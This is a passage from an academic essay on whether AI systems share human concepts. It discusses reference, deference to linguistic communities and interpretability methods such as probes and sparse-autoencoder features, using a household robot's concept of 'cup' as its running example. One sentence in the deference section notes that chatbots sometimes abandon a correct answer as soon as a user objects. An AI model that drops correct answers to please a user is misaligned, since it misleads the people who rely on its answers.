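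Whether a chatbot has the kind of function that Butlin required also depends on how it was made. Training a model on the outcomes of real diagnoses gives it that kind of function, whereas instructing a general model to act as a triage nurse only puts it to a new use. The two chatbots might still give patients the same advice. According to Grindrod, Butlin has since modified his position.

### How a model's words could inherit reference

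Others think that a system's words can refer even if the system has no task that concerns the world. Mandelkern and Linzen compare two ways in which the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants might trace it in the sand by chance, or a student called Luke might read it in a short article, which is all he has ever heard about Peano, and send it to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has made a claim about Peano, which is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

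Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. His word is connected to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Suppose a language model trains on the article Luke read and produces the same sentence he did. Critics say the model has only ever had strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these strings came from people who were using them to refer, and that a word's history can fix its reference even if the user has no access to that history. By the same reasoning, the word "coconut" could refer to coconuts when Bender and Koller's octopus sends it down the cable, even though the octopus can't help anyone build a catapult.

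Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the language community in the relevant sense, which may require an intention to use words as the community does. This intention could be minimal, since small children refer to things without thinking about language communities. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even a minimal intention of this kind, and they don't claim to have shown that models' words refer.

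In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that language models can do without the intention Kripke requires of someone learning a name, which is to use it with the same reference as the
person she learned it from. He assumes that the models have no mental states at all. A speaker who already knows a name usually says it without forming any intention about its reference, so at that stage it is enough that she doesn't intend to use it differently. When she first learns the name, though, something must ensure that her later use continues the earlier one. In people, an intention does this. Koch argues that in a language model the design of the training does it, because developers build models to use words just as the training texts do. A model trained this way won't decide to give a name a new reference, as a person would by naming an aardvark Napoleon.

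Critics have questioned whether the model continues the earlier use. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that people use words to describe a red ball in front of them, to apologise and to warn, and that a model without senses or intentions can't do these things in the same way. This shows that models don't use words exactly as people do, but Koch needs only the reference to stay the same. Green agrees that models' words have their ordinary meanings, but gives a simpler reason. A person who knows some Swahili grammar but no vocabulary can utter a Swahili sentence, and its words keep their meanings although she doesn't know them. Models are also sensitive to grammar, so Green thinks they also produce real words.

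Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from Evans's later account of names. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who know the thing named and can add information from their own dealings with it, from the consumers, who rely on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of all the names they use. Like anyone who talks about Aristotle, they depend on others to keep words connected to the world. If we extend the distinction to words like "cup", a household robot with a camera might become a producer, since it can recognise cups and learn new things about them.

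Grindrod also uses Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a word gets its meaning from its history of reproduction. People keep using a word because it is useful to speakers and hearers, and a new use is meaningful if that usefulness helps to explain why it occurred. The ants' trail is a coincidence that a word's usefulness doesn't explain, but Grindrod argues that usefulness does help to explain a model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people have found the word useful.

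None of this yet shows that a model shares anyone's concepts. The word "cup" on a photocopied recipe refers to cups, but the photocopier has no concept of a cup. Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch and Green all ask mainly whether the words refer, and they set aside whether the system itself refers to anything. To show that the system has a concept of a cup, one needs a further reason to think that something inside it represents cups. Butlin tries to provide such a reason in the first steps of his argument.

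### The objection from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny even that the words a language model produces refer to anything. They argue that a word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced it had suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If that is right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, although nobody recognised it. The exchange might still end well, if someone fetches a ladder and gets the bat down.

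On this view, speakers don't have to think about their intentions. An intention can be implicit, consisting of a connection between a person's internal representation and what she says. Sita has one representation for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and what she means by "bat" depends on which representation led her to say it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that models lack such intentions rests partly on how models turn pieces of text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only at the start of processing. Grindrod explains that current models then repeatedly replace a word's vector with one that depends on the surrounding words, so "bat" soon has different vectors in a sentence about caves and one about cricket.

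They also argue from how models are trained. When Sita is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there. A model has learned to predict pieces of text, so if it intends anything, they say, it intends to predict the next piece. But the behavior that training rewards doesn't determine which internal states training produces. If a state that represented the animal led a model to write "bat", the model would seem to have an implicit intention by their own definition. Whether it has such a state depends partly on what goes on inside it.

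Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, against the externalists, that deferring to other people requires an intention to defer. Kripke's own words support them. They disagree with Koch about whether the intention matters in itself or only because it keeps the reference the same. Koch's position seems stronger for a name with one bearer, since training can also keep the reference the same. His account is less convincing for words with several histories. A model's training texts contain "Aristotle" as the name of both a philosopher and a shipping magnate, and something has to determine which of them a given sentence is about. Green suggests that the context usually does, and that sometimes there is no answer.

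Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that writes sentences just like those of English but with very different meanings. A model trained on its texts could end up with the same internal settings as one trained on ours and produce the same outputs. They use this to argue that models aren't sensitive to whether text is intelligible. An externalist can accept the example because, as in Twin Earth, two systems that are alike inside can differ in what their words mean if they got the words from different communities.

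If models' outputs are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text and give it what they call ersatz meaning. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers think of the animal because nothing else would make the answer relevant. This explains why the answer seems meaningful, but not why answers interpreted this way are so often true. It explains even less about a robot, because generous interpretation can't make a robot pick up a cup.

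### What would count as deferring

These arguments set different standards for deference. The weakest requires only that a system got its words from a community that uses them with a certain meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require an intention. Butlin's standard lies between these two: a system defers if it is disposed to change how it uses a word when it learns that the people it relies on use the word differently. In his example, a chatbot calls a drawing in marker pen a tattoo, the user corrects it, and it stops using the word for such drawings.

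A speaker can accept a correction without deferring to the community. Burge's patient took back his claim because he thought he had been wrong about arthritis all along. Someone who merely learned a new way of talking would have had nothing to take back. One could test a robot for this difference by having it report how many cups are in a cupboard. If it reports six, and its owner then tells it that one is a sugar bowl, it might correct its report to five. It would then be judging its earlier use of "cup" by what people mean by the word.

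It also matters whose corrections a system accepts. Chatbots sometimes give up a correct answer as soon as a user objects. A robot that changed its use of "cup" whenever anyone complained would defer to whoever spoke last rather than to the community. People are more selective, and may believe a doctor about arthritis but ignore a child who insists that a bucket is a cup.

A user's correction may not last beyond one chat, either, since Koch notes that most current models don't learn from their conversations. A model trained on text from all over the world also has words from many communities. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this could make what its words refer to less definite, but add that the same is true of people to a smaller degree.

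These tests again treat communication as evidence. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) counts accepting corrections among the public signs by which we judge that other people refer to Paris or to electrons. We could judge a robot by the same signs, but its conversations wouldn't show where it got its words. To find that out, we would need to know how its makers trained it.

A record of successful communication is very little evidence that an AI system defers to other speakers about what words mean. An owner whose robot has brought her the right thing every time for a year has never had to correct it, so she hasn't seen how it responds to correction. If it has learned from her to call her thermos flask a cup, she could ask a neighbour to tell it that a flask isn't a cup, and see whether it asks which of them is right.

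## The view that internal structure must be examined

The robot's owner could ask an engineer what happens inside it when it hears "cup", instead of arranging more tests. Some philosophers and engineers think she has to do this to know whether it shares her concept of a cup. A year of correct deliveries shows how the robot handled the crockery it encountered that year, but two robots with identical records might differ in whether they classify the first espresso cup they see as a cup. The internal difference between them would have existed throughout that year without affecting what they did.

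Something like this happens when engineers train neural networks. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe what is known as grokking. A network first memorises its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new ones. If training continues long enough, its performance on new examples can suddenly improve, sometimes to near perfection. Someone who tested it only on the training examples would see good results before and after the change. The network's internal structure often becomes simpler just as it starts to generalise, which suggests that a rule has replaced the memorised cases.

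Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that a language task allows far too many inputs to test a network on all of them. Knowing the network's mechanism could let us predict its behavior on untested inputs, provided it keeps using the same mechanism when circumstances change.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the content of a representation from its vehicle, the internal signal or pattern of activity that carries it. The vehicles an engineer finds inside the robot are numbers, called activations, that change as the network processes a picture or a sentence. To learn what these numbers represent, she has to relate them to something else.

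### Probing for a concept

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept off a system's activations. To probe the robot for the concept of a cup, an engineer would proceed as follows:

1. She collects pictures that people have sorted into those with a cup and those without.
2. She runs each picture through the robot's network and records the activations at one stage of processing.
3. She trains the classifier to separate the two groups of pictures using only these activations.
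4. She tries the classifier on new pictures.

If the probe does well, the activations carry information about whether a cup is present, but they may carry it only by accident. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of a set of pictures in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. A probe for "basketball" might then have found the network's representation of orange. The owner had the same problem when the only white thing in her kitchen was a cup. The same remedy applies here, which is to include other orange things and basketballs of other colours in the pictures.

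A probe can also find information that the system never uses. For example, the light in the kitchen pictures may reveal the time of day even if nothing the robot does depends on the time.

### Comparing similarity structures

Another method compares how a person and a system arrange many things relative to each other. Brain cells don't correspond one to one with the units of a network, but we can ask whether two things that are close together for the person are also close together for the system. This is called representational similarity analysis. In one common version, each item *i* has a list of numbers *x*ᵢ, such as ratings or activations, and the dissimilarity of two items is

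*d*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. The similarity of the two structures is then

*S* = ρ(*d* for the person, *d* for the system),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, taken over all pairs of items. It compares the order in which the person and the system rank the pairs, from most alike to least alike.

Suppose the owner's robot groups things by colour, and she groups them by what they are for:

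| Pair | Owner's dissimilarity | Robot's dissimilarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White cup, brown cup | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| White cup, white plate | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Brown cup, white plate | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The owner's ranks are 1, 2, 3 and the robot's are 2, 1, 3. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. A robot with the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 would score 1, although none of its numbers match hers, because ρ depends only on the order. Three pairs are far too few for a real study.

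*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) applied this method to ratings of 766 Chinese words. Twenty people and five language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated each word on ten dimensions such as space, animacy and emotion. The researchers compared how the dimensions related to each other across all the words. Larger models resembled people more closely, although the models' size ranking explained only about 16% of the variation in resemblance. Space was the most distinct dimension in the people's ratings, while animacy was the most distinct in the models' ratings.

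Hong and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of a speaker telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to them. They used the ratings to predict the listeners' brain activity from the speaker's. The models' ratings worked about as well as the human ones overall, but a classifier could tell the results based on human ratings from those based on any of the models by where and when the brains matched. The differences were largest for animacy, emotion and socialness, and the larger models came no closer to people on emotion.

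This is good evidence that systems can predict equally well but be organised differently. It is weaker evidence about what goes on inside language models, because the ratings were the models' answers, not their activations. The models are also much less advanced than today's.

Even a perfect match in structure wouldn't show that the content matches, because the traveller from Twin Earth could arrange her concepts just as her hosts do.

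### Intervening on a representation

Researchers test whether a system uses a representation by changing the representation and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break down the model's activations into millions of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. One feature seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge.

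As evidence for this interpretation, Beckmann and Queloz note that the feature was active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up in various languages and in pictures. It reached its highest values only then, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model's responses kept mentioning the bridge. For example, its answer to a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's was the Golden Gate Bridge.

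Amplifying a feature is a crude test because it pushes the model into a state it might never reach by itself. A more precise method copies part of the model's state from one input to another. Huang and colleagues used this method on a task in which a model has to determine whether a price lies between two limits. Suppose the limits are $3 and $8 and the price is $5, so the answer is yes. With limits of $2 and $6 and a price of $7, the answer is no because the price is above the upper limit. The researchers look for the part of the model's activations that records whether the price is below the upper limit, and copy it from the $7 case into the $5 case. If they have found the right part, the model now answers no, although the price in its input is still $5. The proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect measures how well the researchers have understood the mechanism.

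An engineer could do the same with the robot. She would record its internal state when it sees a cup, restore that state when it sees a bowl, and then ask for the cup. If the robot picks up the bowl, she has found a state that guides its use of the word "cup".

### Freiesleben's demand for testable claims

Freiesleben thinks that researchers have often been too vague about what it means for a network to represent a human concept, and have relied on striking examples. He proposes two testable conditions. A part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the network encounters instances of the concept, and if removing or altering that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. For instance, a part that represents addition should be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network should no longer be able to solve addition problems that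 it could solve before.

Freiesleben applied these conditions to the popular idea that single units in image classifiers represent concepts such as "airplane". An influential study had compared the part of a picture where a unit was most active with the part that people had marked as showing the concept. It counted the unit as representing the concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area the two parts covered, and even its best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 different units matched "airplane". Follow-up work found that removing units lowered accuracy on the related class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concluded that networks probably learn some human concepts but probably don't store each one in a single unit.

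Many researchers have since turned from single units to features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Freiesleben's conditions apply to those too. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used the conditions in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* to examine features of the open model Llama 3.1. One feature, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", did well. It was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and when the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

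Another feature had the label "references to coffee" but was also active on the word "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature responded to the letters "coff", whatever the word meant. These results show that a plausible label can be wrong and that Freiesleben's conditions can reveal the error, but Ronge and colleagues examined too few features to show how common such errors are.

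### Meaning as content that minds can exchange

These methods can find a representation and show what it does, but they don't provide a criterion for when it is the same as a person's. John Wentworth and David Lorell offer an answer in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. When Carol says in a story that the fox jumped, Alice and Bob each update their picture of what is happening. Their minds may work quite differently, but something in Alice's picture must correspond to something in Bob's, or they couldn't use language with each other. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the meaning of a word is this interoperable content, which different minds can exchange.

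They argue that there can't be many candidates for what a word means, because children often learn a word from one or a few examples. Suppose a child's visual input consisted of a million bits, and a word could stand for any way of dividing the possible inputs into two groups. Picking out the right division would take 2^1,000,000 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the known universe. A child must therefore have divided the world into a manageable number of kinds before learning words for them.

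Their simplest model treats kinds as clusters of similar things. Two minds can match up their clusters if three conditions hold:

- **Predictive agreement.** Both expect new things to have the same features with the same probabilities.
- **Mediation.** Once you know which cluster something belongs to, its features tell you nothing more about each other. If you know that something is a cup, learning its colour doesn't help you to guess its weight.
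- **Redundancy.** You can still tell which cluster something belongs to if any one of its features is hidden.

If these conditions hold exactly, anyone who knows which cluster Alice puts a thing in can work out which cluster Bob puts it in. *Natural Latents* (2025) presents the more general result that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that two agents can translate between their representations.

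Wentworth and Lorell tried the idea on measurements of about 150 irises. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points, with one run representing Alice and the other Bob. Knowing a flower's cluster in one run reduced the uncertainty about its cluster in the other from about 1.57 bits to about 0.22, so the two runs shared roughly 86% of the information.

They call the example very much a toy. Both runs used the same program and the same four measurements, while a person and a robot have different senses and learn in different ways. They also don't yet know how to deal with agents whose predictions agree only approximately, as the owner's and her robot's surely do. If the proposal works, though, an engineer would know to look for a variable in the robot that plays the same part in its predictions as the concept of a cup plays in the owner's.

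### When a name can be transferred

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, also start from communication. They ask when a person can safely name a machine's internal variable after one of her own concepts. Given a set of knobs that each change one property of a scene, such as an object's size or colour, she could turn them one at a time and watch the machine's variables. If only one variable changes when she turns the size knob, she can call it "size".

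In simplified form, their definition says that a machine variable *M* is aligned with a human concept *G* if

*M* = μ(*G*, *N*),

where *N* is random noise. *M* must stay the same when other properties change and *G* doesn't. The function μ must also move in one direction on average: as *G* increases, *M* either always rises or always falls. A variable that rose from espresso cups to teacups and then fell from teacups to mugs would depend only on size, but the owner would have trouble reading the size off it. A robot that takes "cup" to mean "white thing" fails more badly, because its "cup" variable changes when she turns the colour knob.

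This definition can detect problems that a comparison with people's labels would miss. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns to report the shape and size of figures at the centre of an image. When the figures later move towards the corners, the variables for shape and size can turn out to carry information about position too. The network's shape and size labels could be accurate for every training image despite this problem.

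The definition also makes alignment relative to a person. A doctor and a patient have different concepts, so a variable that the doctor can name may mean nothing to the patient.

### Translation and shared concepts

Both proposals connect shared concepts with the ability to translate, but two systems can translate well without dividing things up in the same way. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tested this with three image models. They measured translation by how well one model's representation of an image could be converted into another's. They measured concept consistency by whether individual features in one model matched individual features in the other. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the models with different goals:

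| Goal of the training, besides reconstructing each model's activations | Translation score | Concept consistency score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Concept consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |

Training for one barely helped with the other. If the same is true of people and robots, an owner and her robot could translate each other's messages accurately while having rather different concepts.

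The models also needed some common reference points. When Dhimoila and colleagues matched only the models' overall statistics and gave the autoencoders no information about which representations belonged to the same image, the scores were 0.143 and 0.000. Providing this information for one image in a hundred raised the scores to 0.732 and 0.795.

The researchers checked their scores against human judgement. They showed people pictures that strongly activated a feature in one model and asked which of two other sets of pictures belonged to the matching feature in another model. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for those with poor ones, which suggests that people could see some of what the scores measured. But the experiment compared AI models only with each other, so it doesn't show how similar any of them is to a person.

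### Where the label comes from

The main objection to the structural view is that the features inside a network don't come with labels. Researchers label a feature "cup" because it is active on things that people call cups. Suppose one village counts espresso cups as cups and the next village doesn't, and a robot has a feature that is active on all cups, including espresso cups. The label "cup" fits the feature only in the first village, and no further study of the network could show which village is right. The standard is therefore still how people use the word, however much we learn about the network's internal structure.

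The objection applies to every method described above. A probe needs pictures that people have sorted, and the knobs in Marconato and colleagues' account correspond to concepts that a person already has. Researchers often let a language model label features, because there are too many to label by hand, but the model's descriptions depend on what it has learned about how people use words. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) treats these labels as predictions. A feature whose label names a topic should respond to that topic in English, in a Russian paraphrase and in Serbian in both scripts, and failing to respond to any one of these counts as a miss. This test is good at catching wrong labels, but people's usage still determines what each sentence is about.

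Although usage remains the standard, internal structure can show where a system's use of a word will depart from people's. An engineer who knows that the system's "coffee" feature responds to the letters "coff" can predict that it will have trouble with the word "coffin" before anyone has used that word with it.

Huang and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on the model Llama 3, using five tasks and changing the inputs in ten ways that shouldn't have affected the answers. In the price task, for example, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, and the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. They then tried to predict which answers would be wrong. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model's confidence scored at most 0.631. Checking whether the model still made the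 comparisons that had produced its earlier correct answers scored 0.856.

This method gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. It had no such advantage on familiar inputs, and an ordinary probe did better in the price task. Looking at the mechanism therefore helped most where past behaviour was a poor guide, as we would expect if the structural view is right.

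However, the researchers had to know a good deal in advance. They could write down exactly what makes a price lie between two limits, but nobody can do that for "cup". On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where they knew little about the mechanism, their method had no clear advantage over using the model's confidence.

### Distinctions with no human counterpart

Some of what goes on inside a network may not correspond to any human concept. Freiesleben gives the example of a classifier that recognises sweaters by a texture that reliably indicates a sweater but that people don't use. Such a classifier can do well on ordinary pictures and then fail in ways that surprise people. In a well-known case, adding noise too faint for people to notice made a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Freiesleben suspects that people use only a small fraction of the concepts that are useful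 for prediction.

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They point out that researchers usually start with a human concept and look for it in the model, so it is unsurprising that they mostly find human concepts. Definitions can also direct attention to human concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses "feature" for any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, which leaves other representations without a name.

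Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. If a network could be in infinitely many internal states, there would be more ways of dividing those states into two groups than there are finite descriptions, so some divisions would have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, *N*, and 2^*N* possible divisions, most of which would take far too long to describe. But most of these divisions, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, are arbitrary and play no part in what the network does. The same calculation applies to the states of a human brain, so it gives no reason to think that networks differ from people.

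Whether such distinctions exist is therefore a question for experiments. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for internal patterns that recur across many inputs and change the model's behaviour when researchers alter them, but that nobody can describe consistently. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) offers some candidates. It looked for features that track how strongly concepts involve the senses or inner experience, and most of those that tracked this best had no obvious meaning.

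A feature that nobody has managed to describe may still have an ordinary description, and people can learn distinctions they have no word for. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can easily see the difference. If researchers could explain a network's unfamiliar distinction, people might coin a word for it.

It matters more to a robot's owner whether the robot relies on an unfamiliar distinction than whether people could ever grasp that distinction. A robot might identify cups by a pattern in how glazed china reflects light. In her kitchen it would always bring the right thing, and a probe trained on pictures taken there would indicate that it represents cups. If an engineer altered that pattern and the robot's choices changed, the engineer would have reason to test it with a paper cup, which has no glaze.

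## The view that similar or compatible concepts suffice

Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that communication never required identical concepts, so it would be a mistake to demand them of a machine. On their view, it is enough for a machine's concepts to be similar to people's, or at least compatible with them. For example, a robot that recognises cups by their glaze doesn't have quite the same concept of a cup as its owner. Her neighbour may not share her exact concept either, but the two women have borrowed cups from each other for years.

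The view dates back at least to the 1830s, when Wilhelm von Humboldt wrote that people understand each other by striking the same note on their mental instruments, which produces matching but not identical concepts. In *Avoiding Conflict* (2021), Kabbach and Herbelot quote him as an early defender. Interpretations of Gottlob Frege differ. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), Cappelen and Dever read him as holding that two speakers can communicate if they attach similar senses to a name, but Hernández-Conde lists him among those who think communication requires the same content.

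According to some theories, the meaning of a word depends on its relations to all the other words a speaker knows. These theories imply that when someone learns the word "demitasse", her word "cup" changes slightly in meaning, and that no two people with different vocabularies mean the same thing by "cup". Critics take this as a reason to reject such theories, since people plainly do communicate.

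Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, defend theories that represent words as points in a space. All the points can move together without changing their distances from one another, as towns on a map do when someone rotates the map. They argue that only changes in relative distance matter for communication. They built two small language models and found that the representations of words used frequently and consistently changed little as the amount of text grew.

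People can have different conceptions of something and still share a concept with identical content, so the similarity view is needed only where people differ in which things their words apply to. They seem to differ in this way even about "cup", since Kabbach and Herbelot cite William Labov's finding that people vary widely in which vessels they call cups, mugs or bowls.

### Arms and hands

English speakers disagree about whether the hand is part of the arm. Peter Pagin uses this example in *When Does Communication Succeed?* to ask whether communication fails when two people who disagree on this talk about arms and, if it doesn't, why they so rarely notice the difference.

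Pagin holds that whether a difference between concepts matters depends on what the context requires. Suppose a man counts his hand as part of his arm, and the people he talks to don't. This doesn't matter when a nurse asks him to hold out his arm for an injection. But when a tailor asks for the length of his arm, the same difference will ruin the shirt, because he will measure to his fingertips instead of his wrist.

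Gimeno-Simó (2021), in *Book Review*, reports that Pagin attributes people's failure to notice differences in their concepts to pragmatics, or how speakers fit their words to the occasion. Pragmatics could, for example, hide a disagreement about what "arm" means. Someone who burns her hand will say "I burned my hand" even if she thinks the hand is part of the arm, because "arm" would be less informative. Her listener never hears her use "arm" for an injured hand, which would reveal the disagreement.

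The same habit could hide a difference between a robot's concept of a cup and its owner's. An owner who wants an espresso cup will usually ask for "an espresso cup", so her requests for "a cup" will rarely reveal whether the robot counts espresso cups as cups. Even a long ordinary conversation may therefore include few exchanges that would expose the difference.

### The blue book

The logician Rohit Parikh has an example in which one can calculate how much a mismatched word helps. In Parikh (2021), in *The Sorites paradox, Fuzzy Logic, and Wittgenstein's Language Games*, Ann phones Bob and asks him to bring her topology book to work. He asks what it looks like, and she says it is blue. Neither of them knows that they apply "blue" to different books. Parikh gives Ann 1,000 books, but dividing his numbers by 25 produces a shelf of 40 that is easier to follow:

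| | Bob calls it blue | Bob doesn't call it blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann calls it blue | 9 | 1 |
| Ann doesn't call it blue | 3 | 27 |

If Ann doesn't mention the colour, Bob looks at (40 + 1)/2 = 20.5 books on average, counting the one he wants. If she says it is blue, he starts with the 12 books that he calls blue. The topology book is equally likely to be any of Ann's 10 blue books, so the probability that it is among his 12 is 0.9, and in that case he looks at 6.5 books on average. Otherwise he goes through all 12 in vain and then starts on the other 28, which makes 12 + 14.5 = 26.5. Overall, he looks at

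0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 26.5 = 8.5 books.

Ann's remark saves him from checking 12 books on average. If he used "blue" exactly as she does, it would save him 15, leaving 5.5 to check, so their mismatched concepts provide four fifths of the benefit of identical ones. With Parikh's original numbers, the remark shortens the search from about 500 books to about 200.

More generally, suppose there are *n* books, Bob calls *b* of them blue, and *p* is the probability that the book he wants is one of those. The average saving is then

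(*pn* − *b*)/2.

This is positive whenever *p* is greater than *b*/*n*, which is 0.3 here. Ann's remark helps as long as the book she wants is more likely to be in Bob's blue pile than a book chosen at random. If Bob's pile contained only 4 of the 10 books Ann calls blue, he would still save 2 books on average, so a word can help a listener who disagrees with the speaker about most of the things she applies it to.

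Parikh's calculation shows that Ann and Bob can mean different things by "blue". It doesn't support Parikh's stronger conclusions that Ann conveys no proposition to Bob and that words like "blue" have a use but no semantics, because it assumes that each of them has a definite set of books that they call blue, and therefore a meaning for the word. Ann and Bob must also agree about which book is the topology book, or Bob wouldn't know when to stop looking.

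A mismatched word can also do harm. In the unlucky case, Bob looks at 26.5 books, more than if Ann had said nothing about the colour. In *Vagueness Facilitates Search*, the computational linguist Kees van Deemter gives an example in which one of a Chinese emperor's 1,000 eunuchs has stolen a diamond, and a dying witness says that the thief is tall. The emperor's men first search the 500 who are taller than average. If the witness had a looser idea of "tall" and the thief isn't among them, the men must also search about half of the rest, which brings the total to about 750, compared with an average of 500 without any description.

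Van Deemter's remedy is to treat "tall" as a matter of degree. Suppose 100 of the eunuchs are clearly tall and 400 are borderline, and the thief is equally likely to be in either group. If the men start with the clearly tall ones, they search 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (100 + 200) = 175 people on average, compared with 250 if they search all 500 in random order. A robot could recover from a mismatch in a similar way, by fetching the next most cup-like object if its owner rejects the first.

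### Two speakers made from text

Ann and Bob differ over one word. Kabbach and Herbelot wanted to know how whole systems of concepts could differ and still fit together. They represented speakers by word-vector spaces, in which each word has a list of numbers derived from a collection of texts. The texts stand for a speaker's experience, so two speakers with different backgrounds become two spaces built from different texts. Among the seven collections were a mixture of American speech and writing, research papers in computational linguistics, and samples of Wikipedia. The procedure was roughly this:

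1. They counted how often each word occurred within two words of every other word, and gave more weight to pairs that occurred together more often than chance would predict.
2. They broke the resulting table down into components, ranked by how much of the variation in the table each component accounted for.
3. Researchers usually keep the few hundred highest-ranked components. Kabbach and Herbelot instead searched the top 10,000 for those that best reproduced people's ratings of how similar or related certain pairs of words are. This stood for a speaker adjusting to a conversation.

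They measured surface agreement by correlating each space's similarity scores with the human ratings. Choosing components this way nearly always improved the correlation. For the space built from research papers, it rose from 0.34 to 0.51 on one set of ratings.

To measure agreement in structure, they rotated and rescaled one space until it lay as close as possible to the other. They then calculated the remaining error,

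*E* = √((1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|²),

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the positions of word *i* in the two spaces and *n* is the number of words. An error of zero means that the two spaces have the same shape.

Better agreement in judgements didn't make the underlying structures more alike. The error was smallest when both spaces used their top 250 components, but many of the components that best fitted the human ratings ranked much lower. Two speakers could therefore come to agree more in their judgements while their underlying structures became less alike. The experiment only approximates this, because the simulated speakers adjusted to a fixed list of ratings without communicating with each other.

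Kabbach and Herbelot also compared components that were nearly unrelated. The error grew at first as the correlation between the two speakers' components fell, but it shrank again as the correlation approached zero. They call the range in which the components match "agreement", and the range in which they are too unrelated to clash "compatibility".

A conversation adapted from the psychologists Connell and Lynott illustrates compatibility. One person has only met dogs the size of a chihuahua, and the other only dogs the size of a German shepherd. They tell each other that they like dogs and have one at home. They imagine very different animals, but nothing either person says conflicts with what the other believes.

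It isn't clear that the experiment found anything like this. Kabbach and Herbelot give an example with four words, in which two spaces have the same four positions but assign them to the words differently. The components of the two spaces correlate at only 0.3, yet one space fits onto the other almost perfectly. However, each word is exactly as far from every other word in both spaces. If only relative distances matter, as Grindrod and colleagues argue, these two speakers don't differ at all.

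Compatibility also almost disappeared when Kabbach and Herbelot calculated the components using only the words both speakers had. The words they removed were numerous but rare. In one pair of spaces, 62% of the distinct words in the Wikipedia sample didn't occur in the American texts, but they made up only 3% of the sample's running text. Kabbach and Herbelot infer that compatibility comes from what is unique in each speaker's experience. A less interesting explanation may be that components concerned mainly with words only one speaker has carry little information about the shared words, so the speakers have little to disagree about.

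Kabbach and Herbelot conclude that communication is better described as avoiding conflict than as maximising agreement. But people can avoid conflict by not talking for long. If the chihuahua's owner offers to look after the other dog in a one-room flat, the difference between their concepts will become apparent. *Language against Communication* (Kabbach 2024) goes further and proposes a theory without shared meaning or any objective standard of communicative success. That is hard to accept in the case of a household robot, because whether it delivered the cup is an objective matter.

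### When people have no matching concept

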